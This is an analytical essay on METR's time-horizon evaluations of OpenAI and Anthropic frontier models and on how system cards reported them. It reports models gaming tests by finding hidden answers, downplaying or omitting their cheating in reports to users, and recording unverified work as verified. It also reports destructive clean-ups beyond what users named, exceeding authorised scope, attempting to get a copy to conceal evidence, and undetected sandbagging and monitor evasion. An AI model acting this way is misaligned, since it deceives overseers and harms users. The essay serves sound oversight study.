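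That modest allowance would leave the model's horizon far below 40 hours, which is nearly twelve times as long. If GPT-5's horizon were instead at the top of its interval, 4 hours 30 minutes, another step would bring it to 6 hours 45 minutes, and 40 hours would still be almost six times as long. METR could have claimed a wider margin based on the horizon alone. It presumably didn't because a larger jump in ability would also make the other premises less secure, particularly the assumption that the model couldn't deceive its evaluators.

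At METR's long-run rate, horizons grow by a factor of 1.5 in about four months, and the first model to exceed the allowance arrived almost on that schedule. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025, 19 weeks after the GPT-5 launch, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task suite. OpenAI's Codex-Max had stayed within the allowance in November, with a published estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. Whether a model exceeds the allowance depends on the task suite, however. On the suite METR introduced in January 2026, o3 has a horizon of 2 hours 1 minute and GPT-5 one of 3 hours 34 minutes. Repeating that proportional increase gives an allowance of about 6 hours 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 falls short of it at 5 hours 20 minutes.

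METR had claimed that a model within the margin would probably be safe, but had made no claim about models beyond it. Passing the mark therefore did not mean that Opus 4.5 was dangerous or that METR was wrong. The claim was also about OpenAI's successors to GPT-5. METR had OpenAI's answers to its questions, but those did not cover how Anthropic trained Opus 4.5.

The margin also depended on factors other than the horizon. METR later explained that incremental development meant an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, "with no meaningful risk-relevant changes to model affordances or architecture". Affordances are a model's tools and access. A model with a three-hour horizon would fall outside the claim if its reasoning were unreadable, because METR could no longer use the reasoning traces to check for deception.

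METR admitted in the same report that this argument was circular. It had defined further development by how much the model improves, but a developer can't tell before a training run whether the improvement will count as incremental. A developer needs to know how much computing power it can safely add, or how many months it can safely continue. If the model turns out much stronger, the assurance stops applying when it would be most needed. METR said it would define future forecasts by inputs such as time or computing power, and for Codex-Max it used the next six months.

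### An assessment that came too late to act on

METR needed a forward-looking claim because it tested the model shortly before release. OpenAI reports in the card that, if METR had found significant risks, the best time to mitigate them would have passed before METR received access. A company can use a new model in its own research for weeks before releasing it, and thieves can steal a finished model before its release. A test shortly before release cannot reduce either risk in the weeks before the test.

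METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) had made this case in general terms. It argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mostly endanger the customer, whereas AI companies can endanger everyone else by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than a release, since a model withdrawn from sale still exists and can be stolen. It still wanted companies to test before release, but it also asked them to test before widespread internal use, forecast the abilities of coming models, and secure them earlier.

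METR shared its interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the launch. An alarming finding could still have usefully delayed the release, but it would have come too late to prevent whatever OpenAI's own staff had already done with the model.

METR's margin claim partly addresses the problem of late assessments. If GPT-5 and the next step beyond it are both safe, an assessment that comes too late for GPT-5 still comes in time for whatever OpenAI is training next. This works only while models are well short of dangerous capabilities and progress is steady. If time horizons double every four months, a 1.5-fold margin lasts little more than two months, and a three-week evaluation would use up a large part of that.

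Other evaluators later made the same complaint. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, saying that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". METR began to study unreleased models inside the companies that make them. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious version of its Claude model might run itself there without permission.

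### OpenAI's own reason for the rating

OpenAI explains its AI self-improvement rating in one sentence. It found "modest improvement" on all of its self-improvement tests, but judged that GPT-5 had not reached the High thresholds. The table of evidence that follows lists six tests, all OpenAI's, and omits METR's. The six tests cover fixes to public software, code changes by OpenAI's staff, machine-learning competitions, freelance programming, reproduction of research papers, and diagnosis of problems that had delayed OpenAI's research.

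The last of these is probably the best evidence OpenAI had. It consists of 20 problems, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model tested. The High threshold describes a strong mid-career research engineer, and GPT-5 failed nearly all of these difficult problems from that job. METR's curve puts its success rate on eight-hour tasks at about 26%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but one would expect such a difference from METR's warnings about tidy, self-contained tasks.

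OpenAI is less clear about what the six results show together. It describes the tests without giving a score on any of them that would have meant High. "Modest improvement" also describes a change, while the threshold is a level that many modest improvements could eventually reach. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system that can operate a computer, still led on the machine-learning competitions and the freelance programming, which is consistent with GPT-5 not having suddenly become able to do a research engineer's job.

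METR's finding about research speed doesn't fill this gap, although it appears under the same heading. METR ruled out only a tenfold speed-up. An engineering assistant for every researcher might reach the High threshold while increasing OpenAI's output by half or doubling it, which METR's finding doesn't rule out. The finding is closer to OpenAI's Critical level, one sign of which is a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time. The match is still loose because progress also depends on computing power, so making researchers ten times faster might not make models improve ten times as fast.

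The horizon would have been more useful to OpenAI than the conclusion METR drew from it. An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 26 minutes clearly falls short of a strong mid-career engineer. OpenAI could have said so in a sentence, but it printed the 50% figure without making that comparison. The estimate is risk evidence for METR's claims, since a horizon of 40 hours would have changed them, but OpenAI doesn't show that its own rating depended on it.

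METR's other two findings, on sabotage and rogue replication, fell outside OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI's framework suggests responding to autonomous replication by making it a tracked category. If METR had found GPT-5 capable of surviving on its own, the framework would have suggested writing a threshold for that danger when the model was already trained and the launch was days away.

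## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.5: which OpenAI launches carried a figure

Three months after GPT-5, OpenAI again gave METR early access to a model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had built for long programming jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) includes METR's estimate, with a confidence interval and a forecast. OpenAI launched four more leading models by the end of April 2026, but apparently didn't publish a METR estimate for any of them. The table compares the date of each card with the date METR added the model to its public tracker.

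| Model | Date of card | METR figure in the card | METR's own estimate | Did METR test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | 2h42m (75 to 350 minutes) | 2h42m, added 19 November 2025 | Yes, from 4 November |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | None | Added 4 February 2026 | No sign of it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | None under self-improvement or autonomy | Added 20 February 2026; about 6.5 hours in a secondary report | No sign of it |
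| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | None | Added 10 April 2026; 5.7 hours in secondary reports | No sign of it |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | No METR estimate to print | None by 2 September 2026 | No sign of it |

OpenAI also released a coding version of GPT-5.2, covered in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). That model does not appear in METR's log.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes was only 18% above GPT-5's, but when METR compared it with the trend across all earlier models, it fell between the values expected from doubling every seven months and every four months. The 80% horizon rose only slightly, from 26 minutes to about 30, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes.

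OpenAI describes METR's work as lasting two weeks and covering the final version of the model, but the main measurement took less time. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

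Cheating in a few runs had a large effect on the time-horizon estimate. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the interval from ten hours to six. METR did not think the difference mattered for its conclusions, which seems right because both estimates are far below dangerous levels.

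It is less clear that METR measured the model's full abilities. OpenAI had trained it to use compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model can continue past the limit on how much text it can take in at once. METR tried a simple compaction scaffold and OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and both seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. With the Codex scaffold the horizon was below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for other kinds of work. Compaction did help a good deal in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, however. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommended continued attention to whether outside testers were drawing out its models' full abilities. METR may well have underestimated the horizon, but the true figure would have to be about 15 times its estimate to reach METR's 40-hour level of concern.

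METR checked less thoroughly for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, than it had for GPT-5. It examined 81 reasoning traces, about a tenth as many, and only 31 came from its research tasks. It found no sandbagging, but called its evidence weak and said it was not as confident as it would like. In the same system card, Apollo Research reported that the model sandbagged more than GPT-5 on some specific tasks. METR relied more heavily on the result's agreement with OpenAI's expectations and other benchmarks, and on the fact that the model seemed too unreliable to keep up a sophisticated deception.

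### How far the trend could run

METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement. It also concluded from a forecast that, if progress stayed on trend, OpenAI's models over the next six months would be unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to survive independently of people.

METR calculated a worst case by resampling its data many times. In each resample, it estimated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons, and projected that growth forward. It backdated the start of each projection by 60 days because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

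This projection is deliberately aggressive. Extending the 2h42m estimate by six months gives about 4.9 hours if horizons double every seven months, or 7.6 hours if they double every four. METR adopted a higher upper bound of 20 hours because it believed most reasonable projections would stay below that. It added that confidential information from OpenAI, which readers cannot check, supported the bound.

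METR's upper bound of 20 hours, which allows for uncertainty and six months of progress, is half the 40-hour level of concern. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or roughly five hours, against a level of concern of eight hours. The argument still works, but it depends much more than the GPT-5 argument did on where METR sets the level of concern.

To show what a 20-hour limit means, METR listed projects that it expected on-trend models to fail at least half the time. One was to rebuild a Flash video game by interacting with it. Two others were existing tests that people score by hand: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure written to a specification. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of these two tests, counting attempts by an early checkpoint, as GPT-5 had. One stargazing attempt got notably further than GPT-5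 did. The ten failures are reassuring but hardly decisive, because the model's two horizons imply a success rate of about 16% on 20-hour tasks, and at that rate ten straight failures would happen about one time in six.

METR's main reservation was that the forecast assumes no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR had been making projections for only about eight months, so it had little record of how well they worked.

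### What OpenAI repeated in the card

OpenAI published the estimate, its interval, both of METR's conclusions and the 20-hour bound. It also reported METR's view that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short to pose either danger. This fixes the most important omission from the GPT-5 card.

The card's text omits the 13h25m projection, the 80% horizon and the size of the effect of cheating. OpenAI reports METR's view that sandbagging had not significantly affected the results, but not METR's admission that its evidence was weak. These omissions don't reverse any conclusion, but someone who read only the card would think the robustness checks were stronger than they were.

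OpenAI again based its rating on its own tests. It found "modest improvement" on all of its self-improvement evaluations and judged that the model fell short of High. It lists five tests as evidence, and METR's is not among them. METR's estimate is therefore evidence for METR's claims about risk, as it was for GPT-5, but OpenAI's rating does not visibly depend on it.

OpenAI gave customers a different number in its launch announcement, where it said it had observed the model working on tasks for more than 24 hours. That number is running time, and a reader who mistook it for the model's time horizon would overestimate the horizon by a factor of about nine.

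### Where a horizon would have helped

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results from two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, but none from METR. OpenAI used four of its own tests to rule out High self-improvement capability. The hardest test consisted of 20 problems that had delayed OpenAI's own research. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still had the top score on it, 8%, so there was little sign of a jump in capability that an outside evaluator would need to explain.

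The omission matters more for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). A model skilled at hacking could pose risks when used inside OpenAI as well as by customers, because it might copy itself out or sabotage research while staff are using it. OpenAI said it had intended its framework to require safeguards for internal use only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal unaided over a long period. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

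A finding about autonomy thus directly affected what OpenAI had to do, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Some evidence in the card, however, suggested greater autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also thought the results of its simulated network attacks suggested better long-horizon autonomy.

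METR's time horizon is also only a proxy for this ability, and OpenAI had not set a level that would count as too long. But it would have been better documented than most proxies, and a high value could have changed a decision here. METR added its estimate 15 days after the card's date.

OpenAI made the same judgement a month later in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), again without METR. This time it cited TerminalBench and its internal monitoring of similar models, which had shown a limited ability to stay coherent and keep to a goal. The monitoring is useful evidence because it comes from real work, but it mostly concerned earlier models, and Irregular found that GPT-5.4 could solve 5 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with one for GPT-5.2 and none for GPT-5.3-Codex.

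### The estimates that came after release

Aigazine, an online outlet, put METR's estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly 6.5 hours, but wrongly described the horizon as a window within which the model completes half of its tasks. The figure is probably the one METR first published in February. On 3 March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the current estimate may differ.

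Secondary reports put GPT-5.4's time horizon at 5.7 hours, or 13 hours if runs that exploited the tests count as successes. The scoring rule changes the result by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress. A reader could learn very little about this model from a single number without its scoring rule, and the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

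The lower figure is also shorter than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's models had got worse, because METR's intervals are wide and its March correction came between the two estimates. Even the 13-hour figure is just below METR's worst case for April, but the comparison is only approximate because METR had changed its task suite by then.

### What a missing figure shows

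METR warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that someone will use to assess autonomy-related risks. It also measures some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. In every case, it publishes its estimate once the model is public and it is confident in the result. Its list of recent models without a horizon includes GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3, so the gaps are not limited to OpenAI.

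This rule makes it less likely that OpenAI had METR estimates, whether flattering or alarming, and left them out of its system cards. If it had, METR would have been free to publish them at launch, as it did within a day for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Instead, METR published its estimates for the next three models 55, 15 and 36 days after their cards. The 15-day gap is about what METR would need if it had started testing at launch. However, the dates don't show when testing began, because METR says long gaps between starting and publishing are possible.

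According to Aigazine, METR tested GPT-5.3-Codex through access that OpenAI provided, so a missing figure doesn't show that OpenAI refused to cooperate. The model's card describes its release through OpenAI's public API as still to come, so METR may have needed OpenAI's help to measure it so soon.

A more charitable explanation for the gap is that METR may have seen less need for a fresh safety assessment of each later model. Its November forecast covered on-trend OpenAI models until about the middle of May 2026, and all four later launches fell inside that period. But the forecast applied only if no model broke the trend, which someone had to check. METR's check came weeks after release for three of the launches, and more than four months after GPT-5.5's release METR had not published one for that model. OpenAI also did not cite the forecast in its cards for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4.

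A gap in the tracker is evidence about how OpenAI made its decisions, not about how capable a model is. The company was willing to launch without waiting for METR, even when its safeguards for internal use depended on how much long-range autonomy a model had and it lacked a good test for this.

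## GPT-5.6 Sol: one evaluation and three estimates, June 2026

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again gave METR access before release. OpenAI announced Sol on 26 June 2026 as the flagship of a family of three models. METR's November forecast for OpenAI's models had expired about six weeks earlier, so Sol needed its own assessment.

OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning and received a guide to OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which had worked poorly for METR in November. OpenAI also updated its answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had piloted. This was better access than METR had to o3 or GPT-5.

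METR then ran Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks but did not trust the results because of cheating. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. Sol's cheating included uncovering hidden tests and answers. METR did not publish the rate, and it warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It has not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, Sol's immediate predecessor, so the comparison may not include that model.

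### Three rules for scoring a cheating run

METR calculated Sol's horizon under three scoring rules.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.4, the choice of how to score cheating had changed the estimate by a factor of only about 2.3. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 corresponds to about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

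METR's earlier safety argument also can't be made from these results, because it relied on a horizon far below METR's 40-hour level of concern. Sol's interval reaches 40 hours under the strictest rule. The other two estimates are well above 40 hours, and they also exceed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

The best way to score cheating depends on the question. Counting it as failure suits people who want a dependable assistant, because a forged result is useless to them. But that rule, METR's standard, gives the lowest of the three estimates, and showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an estimate that is not too low. Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if no shortcut had been available. In other runs it probably cheated because it was stuck, and excluding those runs overstates its ability. If METR caught all the cheating, an honest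 Sol would have scored between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours, a range too wide to be of much use.

### How a handful of runs can move the estimate

METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which gives 186 runs at six attempts per task. A model as strong as Sol passes most of the short tasks, so the long ones largely determine where its success curve falls to 50%.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model passes 90 of 100 attempts at one-hour tasks. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it passes eight honestly, fails five and cheats in seven. METR's formula then gives the following horizons.

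| Scoring of the seven cheating runs | 16-hour runs passed | 50% horizon | Horizon if one of the five failures had been a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 of 20 | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| Left out | 8 of 13 | 34 hours | 81 hours |
| Successes | 15 of 20 | 256 hours | About 1,830 hours |

The 256-hour figure is the easiest to check. The odds of success are nine to one on one-hour tasks and three to one on 16-hour tasks, so four doublings of task length divide the odds by three. Four more doublings, to 256 hours, bring the odds to one to one, or 50%. If the cheating runs count as failures, the model passes fewer than half of the 16-hour tasks, so the curve must cross 50% before 16 hours.

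Seven of 120 runs, about 6%, therefore change the horizon by a factor of 25. A low overall rate of cheating can have this effect if the cheating is concentrated in the longest tasks.

The last column may explain why METR's intervals are so wide. When a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test, so METR has to extend the curve beyond the data. A slightly flatter curve then crosses 50% much later, so one extra pass can multiply the estimate several times. Leaving out the cheating runs made this worse for Sol, because METR then had no data on several informative long tasks. The top of Sol's interval without those runs, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

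METR's actual calculation uses tasks of many lengths, so no single group of runs has quite this much influence. But the mechanism is the same, and a better rule for scoring cheating would not remove it. METR would need more long tasks, and tasks that are harder to exploit.

### A verdict without a measurement

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because it believed that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this assessment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

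The trend makes a jump to 270 hours unlikely. GPT-5's horizon on the same suite was 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 10 hours by late June 2026, and doubling every four months to about 22 hours. Sol's 11.3 hours falls within this range, whereas 270 hours would be about twelve times the faster projection. But a trend is poor evidence against a break in the trend, which is what an evaluator most needs to detect. o3 had already exceeded METR's projections a year earlier.

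The verdict therefore depends heavily on the benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the company that would have had to pause development if Sol had reached Critical. METR did not list the scores in its post, so readers can't repeat its reasoning. For GPT-5, METR had made its own measurement and used OpenAI's assurances to support it, whereas for Sol it used OpenAI's numbers in place of a measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, and METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

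METR's argument also has an unstated premise, that the best existing models cannot automate AI research either. This was probably true, and other evidence also suggests that Sol was not a great leap. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, put the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. The security company Irregular found Sol's hacking abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a larger improvement. Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Hacking tests don't directly measure research ability, but a model with twenty times the horizon of its rivals would probably have stood out more than this.

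METR's conclusion thus seems right. Even a fairly hostile reader, the blogger thezvi, agreed in *GPT-5.6* that Critical could be ruled out, partly because others had already examined Mythos, which he considered the stronger model. But the conclusion is closer to an expert opinion on OpenAI's evidence than to an independent test.

### What OpenAI printed

OpenAI published two system cards for this launch. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when only a small group of partners could use the models, at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Both cards end their AI self-improvement section with the same passage about METR, which gives none of the three estimates.

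The July card does include a different time horizon. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Sol can manage maths problems of up to 3.6 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A low value is better here because unwritten reasoning is harder to monitor. This estimate is unrelated to METR's estimates for software tasks, but someone searching the card for "time horizon" could easily confuse the two.

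OpenAI's decision to leave out METR's estimates is defensible, since METR had disowned them, and printing 11.3 hours alone would have been worse. OpenAI also labelled the passage as its own summary, linked to METR's post and told readers that the result depends heavily on the treatment of cheating. But the spread between the estimates was METR's main finding, and OpenAI could have printed all three with METR's warning in one sentence to show readers how little the test had established.

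OpenAI's summary is also milder than METR's post in places. METR had called Sol's cheating rate the highest of any public model it had tested in that way, while OpenAI called it "unusually high". OpenAI disclosed that METR had relied on OpenAI's evaluation results, but did not mention the long-term trend, which METR had also relied on. It left out METR's warning about future models, and even METR's explicit statement that Sol falls short of the Critical threshold, which would have helped OpenAI's case.

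OpenAI believes the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence, which can lead a model to keep pursuing a task by means outside the intended limits. It has some evidence for the role of persistence. In simulations, OpenAI had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue real coding tasks from inside the company and used a monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case from actual internal use, Sol ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user had not named. In another, it recorded an equation as verified when it knew it had not done the work. OpenAI noticed the effect could be stronger when instructions emphasised persistence.

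OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. Transformer calculated from OpenAI's chart that about one in 400 coding tasks reached level 3, and did not find that rate reassuring.

Better instruction-following is a strange explanation for breaking a task's rules, unless the model treats the goal as the instruction and the rules as optional. Persistence also doesn't explain why the model would hide its cheating. In results that OpenAI added in July, the UK AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. In its reasoning, Sol often described its strategy as cheating, then played it down or left it out when it reported to the user. Sol is not more prone to cheating everywhere, since in the institute's cybersecurity tests it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

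OpenAI rated Sol below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had judged only that Sol was below Critical, a higher threshold, so as with GPT-5, its finding can't support OpenAI's rating by itself. OpenAI relied on five tests of its own, which cover debugging research experiments, writing fast low-level code, two kinds of model training, and machine-learning competitions. It found that Sol clearly improved on GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult debugging problems and tended to fall back on a narrow set of training strategies.

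The card's text gives no threshold for High on any of these five tests, although it does for the biology tests. OpenAI wrote in the section on misbehaviour that Sol had helped to "significantly accelerate" its own development work. It did not explain how this fits with a rating below High, and a reliable time horizon would have been useful evidence on that point.

The new tests also cast some doubt on OpenAI's earlier ratings. OpenAI dropped the set of problems that had delayed its own research because a review found that some could not be solved under test conditions. The low scores of GPT-5 and Codex-Max on that set are therefore somewhat less reassuring.

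### Whether visible cheating is reassuring

METR focused more on what Sol could do than on what it was inclined to do, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. In METR's own runs and in incidents OpenAI shared, Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, arguing that if OpenAI catches and reports such behaviour, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developer's aims. METR credited OpenAI for extensively monitoring its internal use of the model, telling METR about incidents, and not training the model's reasoning to look innocent.

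OpenAI can only report what it catches. thezvi pointed out that Sol's cheating was blatant, so catching it is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a subtler model. Sol had already tried, clumsily, to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model succeeded at this, OpenAI would record fewer incidents, and its monitoring would appear to work better.

Transformer saw a possible sign of concealment in Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognized the test less often, or recognized it without saying so. Other results don't suggest that Sol is highly skilled at concealment. Apollo also found that Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of one test in about 70% of samples. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Sol could not yet reliably sustain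 subtle hidden reasoning without detection.

METR's reassurance is therefore reasonable for Sol but does not extend to its successors, and METR more or less agreed. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The number of incidents alone won't show whether a model behaves better or hides its behaviour better. METR added that testing before release cannot settle this, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

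### GPT-6 Astra

That problem arose ten weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The card opens with a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which mentions neither METR nor a time horizon. The overview's case for releasing Astra therefore did not rest on a METR estimate, but METR may still have taken part, since OpenAI also left it out of the opening points of the GPT-5.6 card.

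A measure of autonomy would have been relevant to at least one decision. OpenAI held that its framework had not required safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, but concluded that Astra's hacking skill and ability to act autonomously do require them. OpenAI's explanation does not name a test of autonomy or a level that Astra had passed.

Astra also misbehaved much less than Sol in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

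These are large improvements, and OpenAI attributes them to changes throughout Astra's training. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. This combination of fewer visible incidents and weaker monitoring is very close to the situation METR had warned about. It does not prove that Astra hides misbehaviour, since OpenAI mostly saw evasion when it instructed the model to evade. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to state that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

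When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, a finding that bears directly on time horizons. METR had relied partly on reading GPT-5's reasoning to show that GPT-5 was not deliberately underperforming. OpenAI thinks the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would exclude most of METR's long tasks. If that is wrong, an evaluator who measured a short horizon for Astra would need evidence other than the model's reasoning that it had been trying.

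## Anthropic's system cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 5

For each new model, Anthropic has to decide how close the model comes to automating AI research. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based that decision on its own evidence, not on METR's time horizon. It first used tasks it had built, turned to staff opinions when models started to pass those tasks, and later added an index of benchmark scores. METR still estimated horizons for several Claude models and used them in its external review of Anthropic's argument. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, does have a METR section.

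### What the cards contain

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has separate sections for Anthropic's own autonomy tests and for third-party assessments, as do the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. After the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card came out, METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 50 minutes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 supports its autonomy verdict with four tests, none of them from METR. They are a set of hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software fixes, two suites of research tasks that Anthropic built, and a staff survey. Under third-party assessments, Anthropic names two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. They examined weapons, hacking, safeguards and misalignment, but not automated research.

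The autonomy section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same four parts, plus a short addition on internal measures of acceleration. Section 2.3 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers automated research and contains no METR tasks or estimates. Anthropic says it used the same method in that section as in the cards for Claude Mythos Preview and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

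| Model | METR's 50% horizon | When METR published it | What Anthropic mainly relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4h49m | 19 December 2025, less than a month after the card | Its own task tests and a survey of 18 staff |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours, after a correction | By March 2026; the card came out in February | A survey of 16 staff |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | May 2026 | Staff experience, a capability index and internal measures of acceleration |

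The Opus 4.5 figure comes from METR's original task suite, and the newer suite gives a slightly longer time horizon. METR published its estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 too late for Anthropic to include them in the system cards at launch.

### How models outgrew the task tests

Anthropic built its research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, Anthropic could be confident that the model lacked abilities needed to speed up research substantially. Passing proved little, so Anthropic then had to look for other evidence.

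Anthropic expresses many of the pass marks in hours of human effort, so they resemble METR's scale. In one task, the model rewrites a kernel, a piece of low-level code, to run faster. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speed-up represents about one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up about eight hours, and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Three of the tasks have a 40-hour mark.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | 40-hour mark |
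|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 252× | 431× | 449× | 300× |
| Forecast a time series (error, so lower is better) | 5.71 | 4.51 | 5.68 | Below 5.3 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language (share of complex tests passed) | 69% | 85% | 81% | 90% |

Opus 5's 449-fold speed-up is its best result on a single task, whereas METR estimates a time horizon from many tasks, so the speed-up does not mean that Opus 5 has a 40-hour horizon in METR's sense. Results on single tasks can also mislead. On the forecasting task, Opus 5 barely improved on Opus 4.5, released eight months earlier, although Anthropic considers Opus 5 a far stronger model.

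Anthropic's tests were already close to their limits with Opus 4.5. The model scored 0.604 on the second research suite, and Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out that it had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic judged the first suite saturated or nearly saturated, and no longer useful for ruling anything out.

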